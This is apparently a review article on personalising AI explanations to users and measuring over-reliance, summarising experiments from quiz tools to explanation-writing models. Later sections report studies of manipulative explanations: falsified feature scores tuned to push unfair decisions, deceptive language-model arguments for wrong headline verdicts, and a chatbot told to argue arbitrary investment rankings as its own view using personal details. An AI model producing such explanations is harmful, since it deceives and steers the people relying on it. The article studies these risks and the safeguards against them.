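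At the start of each question, a user model predicted how well this player would do with each configuration. It used a numerical representation of the question's text and 14 measurements. These described the program's guesses (such as the gap in confidence between the top ones), the player (such as their accuracy and how early they tended to answer) and the highlights (such as the share of words they covered). The prediction was in "expected wins", a score that rewards early answers. A correct answer halfway through a question earns 0.3, while one at the end earns 0.05 because an opponent would probably have answered by then.

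The software can't find out which configuration suits a player without sometimes showing one that works badly. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the gambler who must decide whether to keep playing the slot machine that has paid best or try the others. Feng and Boyd-Graber used an algorithm called LinUCB, which in its standard form picks the option with the highest value of

θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

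Here x is the list of numbers describing the situation and the option, and θ holds the learned weights, so the first term is the predicted score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix A records what the algorithm has already tried, so the bonus is large for unfamiliar combinations and shrinks as the algorithm tries them. The larger the constant α, the more the algorithm favours trying new things.

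Suppose highlights have a predicted score of 0.20 and a bonus of 0.02, while evidence has a predicted score of 0.17 and a bonus of 0.08. LinUCB shows the evidence because its total is higher, at 0.25 compared with 0.22. If the evidence keeps scoring about 0.17, its bonus might fall to 0.03, which would lower its total to 0.20, and LinUCB would go back to highlights. According to a preprint of the paper, Feng and Boyd-Graber kept the user model's parameters fixed during play. The model adapted to a player only through updated measurements such as their accuracy, while LinUCB trained a personal selector for each player.

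Twenty experts from online trivia forums played 144 new questions against one another in a live tournament, and 20 crowdworkers each answered 60 questions alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber compared the selector with showing everything, showing a random configuration, and showing only the autopilot's advice. Some crowdworkers saw the program's guess without an explanation. The researchers also let the program play by itself, following the autopilot.

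In both groups, players who used the selector had the highest average score among those working with the AI. The experts who used it also beat the AI playing alone, and their lead over the experts who saw every explanation grew during the tournament. The crowdworkers who used it only matched the AI playing alone and scored slightly higher than those who saw every explanation.

The difference may be due to time. The experts' selectors needed about 60 questions to settle. They favoured the list of alternatives at first, perhaps because it is easy to read, but ended up ranking question highlights first, then evidence, then alternatives. The crowdworkers' games ended after 60 questions, so the crowdworkers may have played mostly with a selector that had not yet settled.

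The final order of preference matched one Feng and Boyd-Graber had found in an earlier study of Quizbowl players in general. The selectors may therefore have learned what helps most people rather than each individual. A group that always saw only the question highlights would have tested this, but the researchers left out most fixed configurations to limit the number of groups.

Feng and Boyd-Graber's groups were very small. If they divided people evenly, each group had about four crowdworkers or five experts, so one strong player could noticeably raise the average. They present the results as curves of average scores, without significance tests. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested a different kind of help on a larger group, 1,600 people playing a wildfire-fighting game. The AI limited the actions a player could choose from, and a bandit algorithm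 tuned this help. Players with it did about 30% better than players without it and slightly better than the AI alone.

Feng and Boyd-Graber did not report separately how often players accepted the program's wrong guesses. Wrong answers earn no expected wins, so the selector has some incentive to discourage them, but early answers score so highly that the selector may also encourage over-reliance. For example, a player who accepts every guess halfway through the question, when the program is right 60% of the time, earns 0.18 expected wins per question, while one who waits until the end and is always right earns 0.05.

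### Training a language model on people's decisions

A quiz selector can only choose among ready-made explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. People had to distinguish Reddit posts written by humans from versions rewritten by an AI. The explanations advised them on what to look for, such as neatly balanced emotional contrasts, without giving a verdict.

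Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from volunteers who read ordinary explanations by language models. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how likely a person is to answer "AI" after reading a given post and explanation. They then trained the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 to write new explanations, with a reward of log q, where q is the simulated chance that a person will answer correctly. The logarithm penalises a fall in q from 0.2 to 0.1 as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so the training puts extra weight on avoiding explanations that would mislead most readers.

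Given two explanations of the same post, the simulator identified the more helpful one about 64% of the time. That was still accurate enough to produce a clear improvement in an experiment with 1,277 new participants.

| Explanation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| From the untrained model | 51.2% |
| From a model trained on a language model's simulated decisions | 55.2% |
| From a model trained on people's decisions | 63.8% |

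The low score for simulated decisions is a reason for caution about replacing participants with a language model to save money. A language model acting as a reader judged 76.4% of the posts correctly, while people given the same explanations scored close to chance. Shu and colleagues suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing, which would make it a poor guide to what helps people who can't.

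They also trained a version on 18,891 of people's preferences between pairs of explanations. People who saw its explanations did no better than those who saw explanations from the version trained on simulated decisions. On a second task, identifying the party of a speaker in the US Congress, people who saw explanations from the version trained on human decisions were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for people who saw only the speech.

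Over-reliance is hard to measure here because the reader never sees a verdict to accept or reject, but the explanations did lean one way or the other. When a post was by an AI, 81.4% of the trained model's explanations pointed to features that suggest AI writing, compared with less than 40% for every other method. The overall gain in accuracy doesn't show how readers did with the remaining fifth. If the training made explanations more convincing in general, readers may have done worse with those than before.

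### When people prefer one explanation but do better with another

In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) built a system that tracks both which explanations people like and which ones help them. Participants directed a simulated self-driving car through a city full of roadblocks. At each junction, a digital assistant suggested a direction and gave a reason. The reason was a sentence, a picture of the street with important areas coloured, or a decision tree, which is a flowchart of true-or-false checks. About 30% of the suggestions were the opposite of the best direction.

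Participants could tell from the reasons which suggestions were bad. If the assistant referred to crashes, construction sites or the shortest route, it was working properly. If it referred to something outside the task, such as the weather or the radio, it was malfunctioning, and the researchers had told participants to do the opposite. One bad suggestion was to turn left "because the president's motorcade is in town". The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so these clues were much more reliable than a real model's would be. Participants still accepted some bad suggestions. Some recognised the bad reason but followed the suggestion anyway because the goal seemed to lie in that direction.

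In a first experiment with 30 people, sentences were the most popular form of explanation, and people accepted fewer bad suggestions with them than with coloured pictures. Decision trees were the least popular and the slowest to read, but people who used them were least likely to make two mistakes in a row. There was no sign that people did best with their favourite form.

The adaptive system therefore keeps two records. After each junction, it notes whether the person took the best turn and asks whether they would like more explanations of the same form. For each form, it calculates a penalty:

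penalty = (mistakes × total turns / correct turns) / k

where k is the number of forms with at least one mistake. It then shows each form with a probability proportional to e^(−penalty). Suppose someone has used each form at ten junctions and made one mistake with sentences, two with decision trees and four with pictures. The penalties are 0.37, 0.83 and 2.22, so a system concerned only with performance would show sentences 56% of the time, trees 35% and pictures 9%.

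The same calculation, with "no" answers in place of mistakes, gives the probabilities for a system concerned only with preference. Suppose this person likes pictures and dislikes sentences, so that the preference probabilities are 9% for sentences, 35% for trees and 56% for pictures. The balanced system mixes the two:

balanced = λ × preference + (1 − λ) × performance

A neural network predicts which way the person will turn, and λ is high when it predicts with confidence that they will choose the best direction. The system then favors the kind of explanation they like, but shifts toward the kind that helps them when a mistake is likely and λ is low. The person in the example sees pictures 47% of the time and sentences 18% at λ = 0.8, compared with pictures 18% and sentences 47% at λ = 0.2.

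In the second experiment, each of 60 people used the balanced system and one alternative. The table compares each alternative with the balanced system.

| Alternative | Bad suggestions accepted | Extra steps to the goal | Participants' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | More (p = 0.02) | More (p = 0.04) | More "yes" answers during the drive (p = 0.02) |
| Performance only | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
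| Random forms | More (p = 0.03) | No clear difference | Lower rating afterwards for meeting preferences (p = 0.04) |
| Sentences only | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

At the time, participants approved of getting the forms of explanation they had asked for, but this led them to accept more bad suggestions. Afterwards, they tended to say that the balanced system had met their preferences better, though this difference wasn't significant. Silva and colleagues conclude that people cared more about reaching the goal than about their favourite form of explanation.

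The experiment gives no reason to choose balancing over maximising performance alone, or over showing everyone sentences. It may have missed real differences, because only 24 people compared the balanced system with performance only and 12 made each of the other comparisons. The small samples also make the positive results uncertain. Silva and colleagues ran 20 tests across the four comparisons and found five significant differences. Chance alone would produce about one, and none of the five would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

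A more basic problem is that the system can't set λ without knowing the best turn, and an assistant that knew the best turn could just recommend it. A performance-only system is more practical because it could learn from past cases with known answers and use the same probabilities for new ones.

Selecting reasons by relevance would backfire here, as it would with the newsgroup classifier's message headers. It would probably grey out the president's motorcade as irrelevant, even though that was the only clue that the suggestion was bad.

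### Comparing the AI's answer with a likely human answer

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's answer with an alternative, called the foil. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that plan using beliefs, desires and intentions, found that such explanations were much shorter than complete ones. It recommends making sure the foil is what the user expected, for instance by letting the user name it.

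Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried to predict the foil instead, since people tend to dislike having to answer before they get help. Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle, become more flexible and exercise indoors with others. The AI suggests Pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of Pilates, including its intensity and the group classes. In the contrastive explanation, users read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that Pilates does more for flexibility. This explanation leaves out the respects in which the two exercises are equally suitable.

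The predicted human answer comes from a human model. Buçinca and colleagues first asked 20 people to make 100 choices without AI help. Each choice implied that one exercise was better than the six others, which gave 600 comparisons. From these, the software learned the weights in a simple score:

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

Each g measures one aspect of how well an exercise suits the person, such as whether it is too strenuous or improves flexibility, and each w is the weight people give that aspect when choosing. The foil is the highest-scoring exercise other than the one the AI recommends. The researchers learned a second set of weights from similar comparisons made by an expert in human movement, and used it to determine the correct answers.

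To write the explanation, the software multiplies each g by the expert's weight and subtracts the foil's results from those of the AI's answer. A positive difference favours the AI's answer, and a negative one favours the foil. GPT-4 then turns these differences into sentences.

In the main experiment, 628 participants each chose exercises for five fictional people without help, then for 14 with one kind of help, and then for another five without help. The final five choices tested what participants had learned. The table gives the share of those choices that were correct, adjusted for how well participants did on the first five.

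| Help with the 14 choices | Later unaided score | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – |
| AI's answer with an ordinary explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| AI's answer compared with a predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| AI's answer compared with a random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| AI's answer compared with the user's own first answer | 0.43 | 0.59 |

People who saw a predicted foil learned more than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02), though the final test came only a few minutes later. They did not feel more competent, and how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. The benefit also varied with scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking. With a predicted foil, high scorers reached 0.52 and low scorers reached 0.42.

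But the explanations with a predicted foil did not help people catch the AI's mistakes, probably because of how the researchers created those mistakes. The AI was wrong on four of the 14 choices. To make its mistakes believable, Buçinca and colleagues had it recommend the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose. The foil was the next most likely wrong answer, which was even worse, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and gave reasons for the better one. People who rejected the AI's answer were more likely to choose the foil when they could see it. On these four questions, people with AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

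The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when the foil is correct and the AI is wrong. This will happen in practice on questions that people tend to get right and the AI gets wrong. Seeing the correct answer on the screen could help the user, but it would appear next to an argument against it. Earlier studies found that people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are less likely to accept its mistakes, but over-reliance among people who answered first in this experiment was 0.59, which is not encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found an explanation of why their own answer was inferior especially persuasive.

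Another limit is that the human model predicts the choice of an average person, who may not resemble the reader. For 50 new fictional people, its predictions matched the expert's choices 60% of the time, although the people it learned from were right only 30% of the time. Combining many people's judgments cancels out some of their individual mistakes, so the model was better at the task than most of the people it was supposed to imitate. When its prediction matched a correct AI answer, the software had to use the exercise the model ranked second as the foil, which many readers may never have considered.

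Buçinca and colleagues suggest training a personal model for each user, but their own results give some reason to doubt that this would help much. People who answered first got a comparison with their actual choice, which is the best a personal model could achieve. They learned no more than people who got a comparison with the average person's likely answer. The test isn't quite fair, because the first group's explanation came after their decision and was an ordinary one when they had agreed with the AI.

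### Letting people choose where a classifier looks

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…*, gave users control over the model's evidence. They started with CHM-Corr, which identifies bird species in photographs. It finds the 50 most similar photographs in its training data, divides the new photograph into a grid of 49 patches, and compares these with patches in those 50. Its explanation shows five training photographs of the chosen species and marks the patches that match best.

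In an interactive version called CHM-Corr++, users select the patches they think the classifier should use, and it classifies the image again. In one case, the classifier labelled a cardinal as a summer tanager when the selected patches covered only the body, then switched to "cardinal" when the user added the beak. Users could repeat this as often as they liked before deciding whether the original label was right.

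This avoids the faithfulness problem with greyed-out words, because the new comparison excludes any patch the user leaves out. The new explanation therefore describes how the classifier reached its new answer.

Eighteen people, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about labels, and about half of the labels were wrong. Those who used the interactive version tried new patches about twice per photograph.

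| Correct decisions | Fixed explanation | User-chosen patches |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| When the label was correct | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| When the label was wrong | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The overall difference was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.749), and over-reliance was about 40% with either version. Breaking the results down by what the classifier did after users chose new patches suggests why the extra control didn't help.

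| Original label | After the user chose patches | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Label stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Correct | Label changed | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Label stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the correct label | 65.43% |

Users seem to have treated a stable label as confirmation and a changed label as a warning. This rule is reasonable but fails when the classifier is consistently wrong. Users accepted nearly half of the wrong labels that never changed, and they rejected a quarter of the correct labels that changed. Part of this pattern may reflect the photographs, since people may well misidentify the same birds that the classifier mislabels whichever patches it uses.

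Nguyen and colleagues offer two reasons for the disappointing result. The birds were clearly visible in the centre of most photographs, so the classifier was usually already using the right part of the image. It also can only predict species that appear among the 50 similar photographs, whichever patches the user selects. In one session, it labelled a chipping sparrow as four other kinds of sparrow in turn.

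The participants' knowledge may also have mattered. The researchers recruited them for their expertise in machine learning, not birds, and choosing useful patches requires knowing which markings distinguish similar species. Far fewer people know whether to look at a sparrow's crown or its breast than can recognise the time pressure in Bogani and colleagues' fraudulent emails.

### What each design optimises

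| Design | What it changes | What it optimises | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz selector | Types of explanation on the screen | Early correct answers | Not reported |
| Explanations trained on decisions | Wording | Predicted chance of a correct decision | No verdict to accept or reject |
| Adaptive driving assistant | Form of the explanation | A mix of correct turns and user preference | Lower than with preferences alone or random forms, but no clear difference from sentences alone |
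| Predicted foil | The alternative it discusses | No outcome directly, but the aim is learning | None |
| User-chosen patches | The model's evidence | Nothing automatically, as the user decides what to try | None |

Optimising performance requires knowing which answers were correct, at least during training, whereas people can select the relevant words in a review without anyone knowing whether the model labelled it correctly. This makes relevance easier to use in fields where the right answer takes years to emerge or never does, but it also means the method doesn't check whether the selection improves decisions.

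When the AI is usually right, a system rewarded for users' correct decisions will tend to favour explanations that encourage agreement, because users become more accurate just by agreeing more often. To reduce over-reliance, a designer would have to give extra weight in the reward to AI mistakes that users accept, and include enough wrong answers in the training cases for the system to learn from them.

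## When fitting an explanation to the user becomes persuasion

A designer who can predict how readers will respond to an explanation can train a system to seek any response. Shu and colleagues rewarded explanations that led readers to the correct answer. A lender could use the same method to reward explanations that lead applicants to accept an expensive loan. Both systems would learn what people find convincing, and an applicant couldn't tell from the explanation which reward had shaped it.

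A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right. Here a is the share of correct AI answers that people accept, and o is over-reliance, the share of incorrect answers they accept. A persuasive explanation raises a and o together, whereas an informative one widens the gap a − o by helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Software can persuade people without inventing reasons, by leaving out true ones, changing how much they seem to matter, or rewording them. The table applies each change to the earlier made-up film review, in which the highlighted words supported "negative" by 0.65 to 0.52.

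| Change | Example | What stays accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Omit true reasons | Grey out "superb", "loved", "delight" and "moving" | The scores of the words still in colour |
| Alter their weights | Show "bored" with a score of 0.42 instead of 0.21 | The list of words |
| Reword them | Write "a painfully thin plot" instead of "a thin plot" | The feature, but not its tone |

Selective explanations omit scores without falsifying any, but omission alone can make an explanation favour either label. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to colour some of the ten words and grey out the rest. One shows 0.65 for "negative" and nothing against it, and another shows 0.52 for "positive" and nothing against it. Selecting by relevance picks one of these displays without regard to which label it favours, but a dishonest designer could search for the one that readers find most convincing.

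### Importance scores adjusted toward a target

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) reports the clearest test of whether a designer can steer people through feature scores. The researchers first collected decisions from 272 people, who each did one of four tasks with an AI's recommendations and a score for each feature. Some scores came from LIME or from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. In other cases, the researchers randomly blanked out or exaggerated some scores to see how people would react. They then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the scores. It predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

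Next, software searched for scores that would lead people to the decision the researchers wanted. It started with random scores and adjusted them in small steps, each moving the network's prediction closer to that decision. The researchers also required the scores to favour the AI's recommendation on balance, so that the display wouldn't openly contradict it. Apart from this requirement, the scores had no connection with the AI model, which the software never used.

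The researchers tried a hostile target, which would make decisions unfair to particular groups, and a benign one, which would make decisions more accurate. They tested both on 1,189 new participants, who each made 15 decisions with LIME scores, SHAP scores or adjusted scores.

| Task | Decisions the hostile scores aimed for | Unfairness with hostile scores | Accuracy with benign scores |
|---|---|---|---|
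| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Yes for men, no for women | Rose | Rose |
| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | Yes for Black defendants, no for white defendants | Rose | Rose |
| Is this text biased? | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if it leans Republican | Rose | Rose |
| Is this text toxic? | Yes if its target is white, no if its target is Black | Marginal rise (p < 0.1) | No clear change |

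To measure unfairness, Li and Yin compared how often participants made the same mistake about two groups. In the income task, for example, they took the share of low-earning women whom participants wrongly judged to be high earners and subtracted the corresponding share for men. They also compared how often participants wrongly judged high earners in each group to be low earners. Each of the first three tasks showed a clear change on only one of these measures, so the effect was less consistent than the table suggests, but three clear results out of eight are more than chance would normally produce. The AI's recommendations were the same whichever scores people saw, so the difference must have come from the scores.

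For the benign target, the researchers statistically combined the AI's answer with people's independent judgments, which generally gave better answers than either alone. Accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxic text, where people were already right more than 80% of the time with ordinary scores, which left little room to improve. The method is an odd way to improve accuracy, because the software already had a better answer than the AI's and could have shown it openly. Instead, it nudged people toward that answer with a false account of how the AI had reached its recommendation.

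Participants also rated how useful, transparent and understandable the explanations were, how well they matched their own reasoning, how satisfied they were, and how much they trusted the AI. None of these ratings differed significantly between adjusted and genuine scores, under either target, though this doesn't prove that the ratings were equal. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation and had nothing to compare it with. People using such a system at work would usually be in the same position, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to find out whether someone was steering them.

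Li and Yin's results don't transfer directly to selective explanations. They falsified the scores, whereas a selective explanation either shows a true score or leaves it out, which gives the designer fewer possible displays. Their network also modelled people in general. A model of one user might steer that user more effectively, but it would have far fewer decisions to learn from. On omission, they cite earlier work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who misled people into trusting a model by hiding sensitive features from its explanations.

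The experiment shows that steering users requires little data. The researchers trained each network on data from 42 to 80 people, or roughly 600 to 1,200 decisions. Any company that records how its users respond to explanations could soon have that much, so Li and Yin want companies to protect such records from misuse.

### Persuasive and deceptive wording

Language models have made it easy to reword an explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain its predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive way. Their 320 participants read a few facts about a person and judged either whether the person's income was above a threshold or whether the person, a student, would pass a class. A quarter of the participants saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Everyone learned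 the correct answer after each of the 20 cases.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). The evidence for an increase was weaker with persuasive explanations, and the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put readers off. The feedback would also have shown them that a forceful argument could be wrong.

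In a further analysis, acceptance of wrong predictions rose as much as acceptance of correct ones, and in some conditions more, which may explain why the extra agreement did not improve accuracy. By the definition above, even the neutral explanations were persuasive, although nobody had designed them to be. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but it fits the pattern in other experiments with ordinary explanations.

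GPT-4o's arguments at least supported its own predictions. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested arguments for answers that the researchers knew to be wrong. In the study, 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw an AI's verdict and could revise their rating. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong, and some participants also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

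| Effect on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the effect of a wrong verdict more than 40% larger for both true and false headlines. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suspect that novelty and emotional content made the deceptive explanations more powerful. A simpler reason may be that honest explanations often support what people already believe, so people have less to change.

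When a deceptive explanation's reasons did not support its verdict, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when they did, about enough to cancel the extra effect of explaining. The difference was not significant for true headlines. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were no less susceptible to deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were more likely to believe it after reading one.

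GPT-3 dates from 2020, and current models write much better arguments, although the researchers did filter its output for the best explanations. A bigger difference from selective explanations is that these texts argued about the headlines instead of reporting what had led to the AI's verdict. A language model asked to explain an answer "in terms the user will accept" could easily produce such an argument, while software that only greys out words can't.

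### Fitting true reasons to the reader

The closest parallel to selecting by relevance is an experiment in which the AI used the same evidence for everyone. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and then rank them again. The companies were real but unnamed, and none was clearly the best. For each conversation, the software picked one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of the companies' merits, and told the AI to argue for it as its own opinion.

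The researchers varied two kinds of personalisation independently. With style personalisation, the AI adjusted its tone, punctuation and reply length to the participant's personality. With context personalisation, it connected its arguments to the participant's job, age, income, household and values. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that they would rather own something that lasts.

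In the table, movement measures how much closer people's rankings came to the AI's. Swapping two neighbouring companies counts as 2, and the largest possible movement is 4.

| Measure | Context off | Context on | Style off | Style on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Movement toward the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 | 4.79 | 4.86 |
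| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 | 5.46 | 5.35 |
| Trusted the AI's performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.32 | 5.33 |

Only context personalisation had a reliable effect. More rankings changed with style personalisation too, but the increase was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Neither kind clearly changed any of seven ratings of the AI, including its intelligence, likeability and morality. For context personalisation, the data ruled out all but small differences on six of the seven. This is stronger evidence than Li and Yin had that the effect doesn't show up in ratings.

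These participants noticed that the AI was tailoring its arguments and said it had influenced them more, but they still moved toward its ranking. People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved the most, even though they were less likely to think the AI was right. Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones, but the researchers found no clear evidence that personalisation affected them more.

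The jump from 35% to 59% also makes the effect look broader than it was. Participants rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings shifted toward the AI's top choice by almost the same amount with context personalisation (27.6 points) as without it (27.4). The personalised arguments seem to have changed how people ranked the companies more than how strongly they felt about them. Participants invested no real money, and a ranking of three similar companies is easy to change.

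Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that relevant reasons are harmless if they are true. Context personalisation emphasises the reasons that matter to a user, much as selection by relevance does, and here it moved people toward an arbitrary answer. The result also fits other signs that explanations persuade more when they start from what users already believe or have chosen. Property experts gave more weight to scores that confirmed their beliefs, and Buçinca and colleagues suspected that comparing the AI's answer with a user's own choice was especially persuasive. But the AI in this experiment argued for one answer over several turns, whereas a selective explanation can leave reasons on both sides in colour, as it does in the invented film review.

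### Good intentions and user control

Lai and colleagues defend selection as a way to reduce overload that the user controls, but users can't check a designer's intentions. Li and Yin used the same procedure to produce both hostile and benign scores, and people rated both kinds similarly to genuine scores.

The film-review software's belief prediction model learned which words people consider relevant, rather than which displays make them agree, so its training never rewarded it for making a wrong label more convincing. This was a better protection than the designers' good intentions. A company would lose it by testing several selection rules on its customers and keeping the one that led them to accept the most recommendations.

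The results with panel input are also evidence against persuasion. On the random reviews, the gap between agreement with correct labels and agreement with wrong ones widened from 49 to 64 percentage points. Li and Yin cite the film-review experiments as evidence that explanations fitted to people's own reasoning can increase agreement with an AI, but overall agreement fell in this comparison.

The evidence that selection reduces overload is weaker, because neither panel input nor self-input clearly lowered the workload people reported. Selection may still have made the explanations easier to read.

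User control is the weakest part of the defence, because the participants who caught more mistakes saw a panel's selection and could not change it. Participants who gave their own input had some control, but the experiment did not show that they caught more mistakes. A designer therefore can't cite the fall in over-reliance as evidence for a system that users control, or defend a system based on a panel's input by saying that users control it.

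### Safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is to let users open the full explanation. This protects against omission if the full version is genuine, but it would not have helped people who saw Li and Yin's false scores. Users also have to look at the full version and use it. Participants could open every company's figures and the arguments for and against investing in it at any point in the conversation about stocks, but context personalisation still changed their rankings. These experiments did not compare people with and without the full information, so they can't show how much access helps.

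Another option is to tell users how the software selects reasons. Rahman and colleagues review experiments in which messages influenced people even when they knew that an AI had written the message or personalised it to them. Warnings about a biased writing assistant did not remove its influence either. However, Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance on a language model's answers.

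General notices like these give readers little to act on. A notice beside a film review could be more specific: "Grey words affected this label, but most of a panel of 40 people did not consider them relevant." Rahman and colleagues suggest that an AI adviser should show which outcome it is promoting, whose goal that outcome serves, and which personal details changed its argument. They would also let users remove those details and compare the personalised argument with an ordinary one. They did not test these ideas. Publishing the selection rule may help auditors more than readers, because an auditor can rerun the rule and check that it produces the display users saw.

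There is better evidence for arguing against the AI's answer at the right moment. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each person answered 30 questions, first alone and then with a simulated AI's advice. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of ten. *Adjust for Trust* measures over-reliance only when the person's first answer differed from the AI's. In these cases, doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

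In the main test of this safeguard, the AI added one or two reasons why it might be wrong whenever a user's trust was above eight. At those moments, over-reliance fell by 10–23% and decision accuracy rose by 8–20%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. These counter-explanations worked less well when the AI gave them every time, possibly because users stopped reading them closely. With the overconfident AI, high-trust people who saw them every time did worse than people who never saw them.

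The researchers also tried the opposite adjustment, giving reasons in favour of the AI's answer when trust was below five. This reduced under-reliance by 13–31% at those moments. They then tested both adjustments together with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on the science questions, with 30 people in each group.

| Outcome | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
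| Correct answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Some of this improvement may not depend on the explanations' content. In another experiment, making trusting users wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced their mistakes, even though they received no new information. The comparisons are also imperfect because the adjustments could change people's later trust, so the high-trust moments in the two groups may have involved different people and questions.

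The bigger obstacle is knowing how much a user trusts the AI. Few people would rate their trust after every decision, and in most jobs people don't learn the right answer seconds later. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of earlier questions, such as the AI's recent accuracy. None scored above 0.5 at identifying moments of high or low trust, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A system that relied on these estimates would often argue against the AI's answer when the user already doubted it.

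A company could also misuse the method by keeping only the half that persuades doubtful users. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using it to manipulate people and recommend telling users that the AI is tracking their trust. They did not test whether the counter-explanations still work once users know about the tracking.

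## How to test a selective explanation before relying on it

Before a company gives users a selective explanation, it needs to know whether they will make better decisions with it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes an explanation's behavioural value, which is the improvement people actually achieve with it, from the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from it. If a test finds no improvement, this ideal gain helps to explain why. When it is high, people are failing to use the explanation, and a better display might fix that. If the ideal gain is also low, the explanation has little to offer anyone.

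The test should have people make the same decisions they will make in practice, on cases with known answers. For the film-review software, they would judge whether reviews are positive or negative while the AI's label is on the screen.

### Comparison groups

Comparing selective explanations only with full ones doesn't show what caused any difference in results. Testing seven groups would answer most of the remaining questions. One group judges the reviews without AI, and each of the other six sees the AI's label in a different display.

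| Display | Compare with | What the difference isolates | If the display does no better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | No AI | The AI's advice | People may not need the AI |
| Full explanation | Label alone | The highlights | Consider dropping them |
| Words greyed at random | Full explanation | Having fewer coloured words | Less colour is no help by itself |
| Panel's selection | Words greyed at random | The panel's shared knowledge of what matters | Don't recruit a panel |
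| Another user's selection | Words greyed at random | What one person's judgment adds for someone else | One user's input doesn't help others |
| User's own selection | Another user's selection | Personal fit | Don't ask each user for input |

The random display has to grey as many words as the selective ones. If the panel's selection greys three of a review's ten highlighted words, the random display should also grey three. Personal selections may grey more or fewer words than the panel's, so a difference in results could come from either the personal fit or the amount of colour. An easy fix is to grey the three words with the lowest predicted relevance in every selective display, provided that the finished product will follow the same rule.

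*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) tested personal fit with nearly the same groups. 122 people wrote about four offers, such as a phone plan and a meal-kit service, and software inferred a profile of the kinds of fact each person emphasised. The participants then read explanations of recommended films, concerts and other activities. Everyone got the same six sentences about each activity, but in an order based on their own profile, another participant's or the average of everyone else's. In a fourth version, a language model chose the order. People later answered 86.5% of questions about the explanations correctly with their own order, 66.0% with another person's and 63.9% with the average one.

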